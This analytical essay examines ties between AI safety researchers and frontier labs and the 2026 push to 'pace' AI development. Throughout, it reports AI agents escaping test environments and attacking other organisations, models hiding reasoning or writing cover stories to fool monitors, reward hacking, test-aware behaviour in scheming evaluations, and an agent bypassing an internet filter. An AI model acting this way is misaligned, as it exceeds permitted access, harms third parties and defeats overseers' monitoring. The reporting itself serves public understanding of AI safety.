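For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted over 150 professionals whose job was to make AI products fair and responsible, and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Four of those who agreed to talk refused to be recorded.

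Labs have made some improvements to their written policies. Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's written commitments at 90% for a culture of speaking up. Such commitments are not evidence that employees trust them. After his dismissal from OpenAI, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. He was hardly neutral by then, but employees may well conclude from three dismissals that speaking up is risky, whatever the real reason for them.

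### Reluctance to criticise friends

If friendship biases safety researchers, we would expect them to criticize labs more harshly in private than in public, and to go easier on labs where their friends work. Kerry Vaughan reported the first pattern in 2022, saying that people in AI safety agreed with the case against labs but didn't want anyone to say it aloud. They may have kept quiet to preserve their influence over labs rather than their friendships with staff, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

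A fair test of the second pattern would compare what the same researchers wrote when two labs did similar things. The dispute has so far relied on anecdotes, some of which suggest bias and some of which don't. Leike publicly criticised colleagues he had worked with for years. Toner praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI in the same paper, but she could have been right about both.

Friends also tend to share opinions from the start. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describes it as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. The researchers examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They found that these activities reinforced each other, and that members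 had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

In an interview for Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described how people entered the AI safety community. Many had studied computing, mathematics, physics or philosophy and read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They published much of their research on forums without peer review and built on each other's work very quickly. Ahmed is a critic who called much of the work speculative and said institutions had fallen for hype, so a member would presumably have given a warmer account.

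Her team's work makes capture harder to diagnose, because when a safety researcher agrees with a lab founder, the cause may be a book they both read at university. The work also suggests that hiring evaluators with no lab ties wouldn't guarantee a fresh view if they all came from the same student groups. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, attacked METR on roughly these grounds when he questioned its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

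### What ethics workers told interviewers

The 25 interviews by Ali and colleagues show how depending on colleagues' goodwill every day affects people whose job is to raise objections. Most interviewees were current or former ethics staff at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The researchers also spent about 40 hours observing public talks and industry events.

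The ethics workers mostly found their colleagues friendly. Engineers said they were happy to help but had launch deadlines to meet. Managers rewarded progress on measures such as revenue or monthly users, which fairness work rarely improved. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Few of them had the authority to require a change, so they had to win people over. One woman said of asking engineers for help, "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much."

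An interviewee whom the researchers call Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. This is sensible, and OpenAI's alignment team succeeded with InstructGPT in much the same way. But someone who keeps presenting problems as product improvements will eventually stop raising the ones that can't be presented that way. An outsider couldn't easily tell whether Kate had been captured or was just good at her job.

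Another interviewee, Dave, had started his company's work on AI ethics but left because he expected to become the person who had to stop a launch, with no protection. He said people in such jobs are often too junior to make that decision. *Organization Matters* (2025) is based on interviews with 17 people who test generative AI for harmful behaviour, including two company testers aged 19 and 20.

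The ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study seem to have been held back more by a lack of power than by changed beliefs. They still saw the problems, and several complained bitterly about them. The sample was small, and the people most afraid of their employers probably refused to take part. The interviewees worked mostly on fairness, at companies with 6,000 or more employees. Safety researchers at AI labs may have more standing, since the founders of several labs said they shared these researchers' fears.

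### What access has revealed

People who work closely with labs can answer that researchers who keep their distance lose access. In 2025 OpenAI let Apollo Research study two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, for signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Apollo could read the models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI hides from ordinary users, and the two organisations tested versions that OpenAI had trained to avoid covert behaviour.

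In Apollo and OpenAI's tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' reasoning also referred more often to the possibility of being tested, and this awareness explained part of the improvement. Both organizations published this caveat with the result and included extracts from the reasoning. An outsider who saw only the models' answers would have concluded that the training had almost completely succeeded. OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper, so it was not an independent audit.

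METR's investigation with the non-profit Redwood Research was more awkward for its host, OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. METR examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and messages to each other. In August it reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face could see that it was under attack, but working out why required OpenAI's records. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR also found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheating on difficult tests.

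OpenAI already knew about the attack, and Hugging Face had disclosed it, so cooperating with METR did OpenAI less harm than revealing a secret would have. Access also can't make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from such results about how a model behaves in other settings. Still, both cases produced facts that critics of the labs now use, and a safety community that had cut its ties to the labs would not have those facts.

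The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a broader defence of working on safety from inside a lab. He states at the start of his essay that he works at Anthropic and speaks only for himself. He supports what he calls capability restraint, which includes slowdowns by a single lab, national regulation and international agreements. He argues that safety research takes time, and that anyone who admits humanity might need that time but refuses to slow down has a plan that amounts to dying.

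Carlsmith disagrees with advocates who want the safety community to nearly abandon technical work and campaign for restraint, because the time gained is useful only if somebody uses it to learn how to make AI safe. He puts particular hope in AI systems that can do alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow. He also worries that international restraint could concentrate power or let authoritarian governments gain ground.

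A critic could say that this is just what a lab would like its philosopher to believe. He condemns reckless racing but also recommends the work he is paid to support. However, he also wants to make it illegal for a company to go ahead with potentially catastrophic AI until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. This rule would bind his own employer and, as he notes, require vastly more than AI companies have to do now.

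Carlsmith described capability restraint and safety research as complementary goals in a March 2025 essay, when he worked at Open Philanthropy. He moved to Anthropic that November, so his salary there can't have caused this opinion, although it could make him slower to abandon it.

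## Lab employees and leaders ask for ways to slow AI in 2026

Carlsmith argued for restraint as one employee with an unusual job. In late July 2026, more than a thousand AI lab employees, including several of the people responsible for making models more capable, signed a public letter about how to slow AI down if that became necessary. By mid-September, the head of Anthropic was calling for an actual slowdown, and the head of OpenAI said he agreed.

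### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If so, AI might improve faster than anyone can learn to understand or control it. The world may then need "the option to buy time", but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has a good way to slow everyone at once. The statement asks the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

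Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of AI development, which may include slowing it. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who thought AI was moving at the right speed, or even too slowly, could sign because they wanted a way to slow it later. The letter doesn't list the tools for pacing, but they would presumably include a way to check what rival labs are training and an agreement on who decides when to slow down.

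Several leading signatories run the research that makes models more capable, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. Safety researchers Jan Leike, Chris Olah and Anca Dragan also signed, as did Joshua Achiam, who had objected to OpenAI's subpoenas the year before. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 names the day after the release and noted that Musk's xAI was the only conspicuous absence.

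John Schulman, whose motives Christiano and his critic had argued about in 2022, was now chief scientist at a newer company, Thinking Machines. He wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. In the version of Grace's arms race where each player wants to match the other, a worried player builds anyway unless they believe the other would hold back. A public list of names might change what they believe, because it reveals worries that would otherwise stay private.

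OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, though they had taken different positions in June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI, while OpenAI had said that no single lab or company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules. The letter was consistent with both positions because it asked the US government to create the option Anthropic had described. OpenAI's endorsement was cautious, saying that AI might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

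### How many employees signed?

On 28 July the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the names on the website with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz passed on the results. The last column below is illustrative and assumes that a quarter of each company's staff are researchers and that every signatory is a researcher.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff | Share of researchers, on the assumption above |
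|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 13% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 8% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% | 17% |

These companies also employ salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the share of all staff probably understates support among researchers. The last column probably overstates it, because some signatories are not researchers. Jack Clark, for example, heads Anthropic's work on public benefit. Trask counted signatures by searching the page for each company's name, and LinkedIn profiles can be out of date. The staff total in the Google row is far too small for the whole company, so he seems to have compared signatories from all of Google with the staff of DeepMind alone.

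People who didn't sign the letter didn't necessarily oppose it. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) was written by someone who was on holiday while the letter circulated and later declared themselves "categorically in favor" of it. Others may never have seen it, since the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. But a letter can reach nearly everyone at a lab when staff care enough, as the one demanding Altman's return did at OpenAI in 2023. Those signatories had jobs and a share sale at stake, and nothing similar depended on the 2026 letter.

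Signing also carried very little risk once employers had endorsed the letter, so some people may have signed to please a boss. That pressure should have been greatest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed. About 90% of the staff there didn't sign, which suggests that the pressure was weak.

### Why 2026 and not 2023?

The 2023 pause letter had no prominent signatories from OpenAI or Anthropic. The friendships between safety and capabilities researchers already existed then, so they can't by themselves explain the change, but they may have helped. Amodei, Olah and Schulman had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* together ten years before they signed, and it is easier to bring a letter to a rival company if you know its chief scientist.

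Mowshowitz gave much of the credit to the wording. The drafters asked for preparations rather than a slowdown, replaced "pause" with the unfamiliar word "pacing", and didn't spell out the threat to human survival. Signatories' comments support him. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether or when it would be necessary to slow AI development, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. He would hardly have signed a demand for an immediate pause. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". He would presumably have signed something much stronger, but the mild wording didn't deter him.

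Only about a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Mowshowitz wrote that this changed his mind about how urgently OpenAI needed to stop and fix its models. But the signatories wrote about automated research, not hacking, and Anthropic had proposed an option to pause in June. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who thought the lab employees he knew had begun to change their attitudes that month, as they saw more capable and persistent models in internal tests. If he was right, the idea didn't come from the attack, though the attack may have persuaded more people to sign.

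In 2023, a researcher could dismiss a call for a pause because they thought AI was too weak to be dangerous. Someone who has watched a model do their own job can't dismiss it for that reason. Both the wording and the models changed between the two letters, so comparing the letters can't show which change mattered more. I suspect the models mattered more for people who wanted an actual slowdown, and the wording for people like Ball.

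### Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

On 8 September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He was a capabilities researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes a thread in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

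Coxon also explained why people who fear AI keep building it, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report that reproduces more of the thread. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He added that executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press and admit their fears in private.

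In 2022 Kerry Vaughan had described the reverse, with safety advocates keeping quiet about their criticism of labs. If both accounts are right, each group would have underestimated how much the other agreed with it, and the safety advocates who worried about offending capabilities researchers may have worried too much. Coxon's account of his colleagues' private views is second-hand, and he had just decided to leave them.

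*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's thread that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The thread drew more than 150 million views. Despite Hirschman's concerns about critics who leave, Coxon almost certainly reached more lab employees by resigning than he could have by staying.

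### Amodei's case for slowing down

Four days later Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that labs "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. In an earlier essay he had dismissed a substantial slowdown as unrealistic, partly because authoritarian countries would carry on. He now gave two reasons for changing course:

- Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.
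- In the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had pursued targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The forecast in the second reason is his own estimate, and he didn't show how he reached it. The attack itself is well documented.

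Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access to check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rival companies can agree on. The third step was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, mainly China, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

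The evaluators matter in an arms race because a lab that would slow down if its rivals did needs to know whether they have. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But an evaluator who needs a lab's consent to publish can't do much to reassure that lab's rivals, and the evaluators' contracts differ a lot on this.

Amodei also defended his earlier opposition to a pause. He thought the idea had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what labs would do with the time. Models weren't yet capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

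He has a point that alignment research became easier once there were misbehaving agents to study. But the Future of Life Institute said in 2023 that the pause it wanted was for writing shared safety rules and arranging outside audits. Amodei's first two steps are much the same. Rules written for GPT-4 would have needed constant revision, but by September 2026 the labs might have had three years' practice at writing them together.

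### OpenAI's leaders agree, up to a point

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown on 6 September, the same day that OpenAI reported that its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Later that week, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other labs, though some might refuse (Ghaffary and Metz, *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*).

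When Amodei's essay came out, Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He also promised to match the commitment on embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" without specifying what he agreed with. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

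In October Altman took his staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would discover how hard it is to get every developer to agree on one. On 22 November Pachocki published an essay that gave figures on OpenAI's progress in pretraining and called for "common limits" that labs could pass only if they understood how their models behave. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) reported that Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Publishing the figures was a useful gesture, because competitors can't agree on a limit if none of them will admit how far along they are.

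Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had a different priority. A memo from him made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure ahead of a stock market listing planned for 2027, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 4 December 2026). Discounting means that money counts for less the later it arrives. If Brockman used the term in this financial sense, a safety delay would lower the number he had asked employees to raise, even if customers paid the same amount six months later. A company can pursue revenue and still accept a limit that also binds its competitors, but with this target OpenAI seems much less likely to choose to wait alone.

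### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five elements for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they obeyed it.

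The speed limit is the most concrete of these proposals, and Anthropic adopted a short version as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Staff can use the model for safety research in the meantime. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before using it to build the next one. Amodei compared it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. He asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

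In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumed for the sake of argument that Claude would reach the dangerous level six generations after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six of the 14-day waits in Anthropic's experiment add up to 12 weeks, far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk. Six of the 60-to-90-day waits in the proposed law add up to 12 to 18 months, which could be just long enough.

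Even those totals are too generous, because the wait applies only to the newest model and researchers can keep using the previous one. The limit slows development a lot only if each new model is much better at AI research than the last, which is also when a slowdown matters most. Another advantage in this dispute is that nobody loses their job, and capabilities researchers only go without a new tool for a while.

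Amodei's second essay also makes an unusually specific argument for the influence claim. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Labs need good researchers, so this is a plausible way for staff to change them. But Amodei gave no examples and had an incentive to think well of his own strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the method but suspected that some candidates mention the practice because it helps them get hired.

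### Staff who think their strongest models are too dangerous to release

On 24 November, between Pachocki's essay and Amodei's second one, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models that had become difficult and at times impossible to control in tests.

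They blamed two problems. Models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning as they become more capable. Researchers used to catch much of this cheating by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but some of the newest internal models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

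The staff disagreed about the remedy. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, some thought the problems were fixable and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A middle option was to use the strongest models only inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since it came from an internal test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

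Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and felt that those executives had become "out of touch with the severity of safety risks", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. So by November, some staff thought that leaders who had publicly agreed to pacing were still too relaxed.

Two dozen anonymous sources out of roughly 16,000 employees can't show how common these opinions are, especially since alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the sources do show that some people inside the labs supported a complete halt, a demand that safety advocates in 2022 expected to sound insane to lab staff.

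### Is it regulatory capture?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of trying to achieve regulatory capture by frightening people. Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules to suit themselves, usually by making life harder for smaller competitors. It is a different problem from the capture of safety researchers.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar case against Amodei's second essay, which he called the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that when labs with many lawyers are regulated, they end up writing the rules themselves and shutting out competitors. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it.

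The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Large labs can afford audits and embedded evaluators much more easily than newcomers can, and a general limit on progress could keep today's leaders ahead. The speed limit is a poor way to hurt small rivals, because it restricts whoever has just built the most capable model, and Anthropic was already following its own version. Amodei also opposed using the law to weaken liability, although a company seeking protection would normally want weaker liability.

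Both labs had a lot of money at stake, and a reputation for caution may be good for business. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the second essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One day's share price is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have seen the essay as a threat to profits. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the ordinary signatories, although many of them own shares, and weaker still for Coxon, who asked for a stricter limit than his employer did and resigned.

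Mark Zuckerberg doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down, even though Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter. On this view, no agreement is necessary because a lab can always hold back its own unsafe model. The signatories answer that competition puts a lab that holds back alone at too great a disadvantage. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that labs whose models prove unsafe should shut down and that their civil and criminal liability would be "incredible", but he considered the current fears a distraction, Tom's Hardware reported. Liability gives labs a strong reason to avoid ordinary accidents, but less reason to avoid a disaster so large that they could never pay for it. Amodei argued that the US needs regulation as well.

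### Critics who want a stop

Other critics thought the labs were asking for far too little. Häggström compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing from 90 km/h to 50, then changed the 50 to 85 after reading the second essay. He wants the car to stop. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The two disagree mainly about how likely careful engineering is to work, and someone who expects it to fail won't be satisfied by a délay of any length.

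Mowshowitz made a related objection to Anthropic's wish to lead by example. He argued that Anthropic has to stay near the front to pull other labs towards better practices, but that doing so also pulls them towards superintelligence. This may be worthwhile if Anthropic's practices are good enough to prevent a catastrophe, but he considers them woefully inadequate.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a more drastic first step than the lab leaders did. The government would order a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that labs use only internally. It could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models for users, which would leave none for training new ones. The group favours starting with this because it is simple, then moving to more refined methods. The July signatories asked the government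 to develop this kind of tool, though many of them might not want anyone to use it yet.

### The 2022 prediction about hostile researchers

In 2022 Steven Byrnes predicted that AI researchers would see anyone who tried to slow their work through regulation as an enemy. In 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI asked the government to prepare to slow that work. An outside campaigner who makes the same request isn't betraying these scientists, since they made it themselves.

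But Byrnes may have been right about how researchers would have reacted at the time. The comment on lc's post that was probably his made an exception for researchers who already accepted the danger. By 2026 many more researchers accepted it, and the people asking for ways to slow AI were their colleagues. There was still hostility from a White House adviser, a start-up founder and the accelerationists who attacked Anthropic in November, but most of it came from people who had never belonged to the alliance between safety researchers and labs.

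Alexander can also claim some support. In 2022 he hoped friendly companies might agree to slow down together as superintelligence came closer, and in September 2026 the heads of two of them said they wanted to. The 2023 campaigners can reply that they asked first. Amodei links to their letter as an early source of the idea, though he thinks it came too soon. Neither side can show that its approach produced the change, because both had been at work for years when the models began to frighten the people building them.

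The July letter was also only a mild test of researchers' goodwill, because nobody lost a project, a promotion or computing power over it. Anthropic's 14-day wait stops capabilities researchers from using their newest model for the work they most want it for. Their reactions to that wait, and to the much longer one that Amodei has asked Congress to impose, will be better evidence about Byrnes's prediction than their signatures on the letter.

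## Why labs paused, delayed or went ahead in 2026

Several labs made decisions in 2026 that cost them time and money. These would be much better evidence for the influence claim than the July letter if safety staff helped to bring them about. A pause that follows a request from staff doesn't prove that the request worked, because a company whose agents have just broken into another company has plenty of other reasons to stop. Four questions help to tell the causes apart:

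1. What triggered the decision?
2. Who made it?
3. What had safety staff asked for beforehand?
4. Did labs with weaker ties to the safety community do the same?

The labs have said a good deal about what triggered their decisions but much less about who made them and who argued for what, since they nearly always write "we".

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped its 2023 promise to stop training if safeguards fell behind. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". In 2022 Alexander had used nearly the same argument against shaming the careful labs.

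Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework after he moved to the company. He had pushed for the change for about a year, and no incident triggered it. He had earlier joined OpenAI's board under the 2017 grant and later worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks. The old framework would probably soon have required Anthropic to protect its models from government-backed hackers, and he saw no way to manage that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or taking an equally drastic step. He thought that if one company paused while nobody could prove the risk was high, most people would see it as a false alarm.

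Karnofsky, a member of the safety community, had a great deal of influence on a lab's policy and used it to remove the commitment that many safety advocates valued most. A critic could call this capture. Karnofsky could answer that voluntary pauses had never been a main goal of the frameworks, and that METR's 2023 proposal already let a company continue in some circumstances if its rivals did. Safety-minded people disagreed in this case about which option was safer, although people who want labs to listen to safety staff tend to assume that the staff will ask for the more cautious one.

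### Work that Anthropic stopped before the summer

In February Anthropic also discarded three days of training on a new model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding too many disclaimers in order to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before these habits appeared, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

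In a bigger interruption in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. Teams were producing tasks faster than anyone could check them, and the company had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach it to hide what it is thinking. Staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as loopholes that let a model cheat, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

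That same month, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers temporarily left model training, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic worried that Mythos was now valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to try to steal it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post mostly hostile to Anthropic, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

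The incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July can't explain these decisions, which came earlier. Findings by monitoring and security staff seem to have changed what the rest of the company did. But the account of the rollback, the freeze and the security effort dates from 31 August, when Anthropic was already explaining how its models had broken into three organisations' systems and had good reason to show it had been careful.

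Anthropic did include unflattering details. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. Depending on the reviewer, a warning could therefore lead to a month-long freeze or to no action.

To find out what faulty tasks can do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did nothing as bad in the same cybersecurity simulations. This makes the April freeze look worthwhile, though 80 faulty tasks at once is unusually many, and the experiment can't show how much harm the freeze prevented.

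### The Hugging Face attack and the August pauses

As soon as OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

A second problem arose on 7 August, when OpenAI's tests could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Astra was not involved in the attack. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, and the company told the White House about its plans, Axios reported.

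On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, as did many research jobs involving Astra. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

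OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of the cause. In its post, it said that both the attack and the evidence about Astra had added urgency, but it told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The attack is the only plausible trigger for the first stop in July, though a company naturally prefers to say it acted from foresight. The restrictions on Astra do appear to result from an evaluation. Both the attack and the evaluation probably contributed to the two-week pause, which OpenAI used to test its research systems for weaknesses and extend its monitoring.

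OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model runs being monitored. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of a different total, but after the attack it seems to have provided within weeks the sort of resources that the team had spent months asking for. OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run that used tools. It didn't say whether safety staff had asked for wider coverage before July.

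The Astra slowdown is better evidence of safety staff's influence. They had written the rule in advance, in a framework that OpenAI published in 2023, when following it required no sacrifice. OpenAI followed it in August 2026, even though that delayed a flagship model. Who decided also matters less here, because the published rule had largely settled what the company should do. OpenAI could have weakened the rule first, as Anthropic had done in February, but it didn't. The delay was still short, since Astra came out in September. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework, now that its models were reaching the levels imagined in it.

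OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its own records. Staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. An outside testing company had left internet access on by mistake. Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped the riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, and the pauses didn't apply to models customers were already using.

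The LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* considered the reinforcement learning pause the important one, though it seemed smaller than OpenAI's. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also linked the pauses to the incidents. In this case a safety review found the problem, but only because an accident at another lab had shown staff where to look.

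Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Safety staff can therefore be limited by their tests as well as by a lack of influence. Even if managers follow every recommendation, nobody will recommend stopping for a danger the tests missed.

Staff may also have pressed privately for the August pauses. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, the chief executive of the company Every, described "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers". He doesn't work at a lab, and researchers could be concerned without having asked for a pause.

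### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September an OpenAI agent got around a filter that should have kept it off the internet and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, and the pause was still in effect on 29 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The company also added monitoring designed to flag odd behaviour within 15 minutes, compared with its August target of 30.

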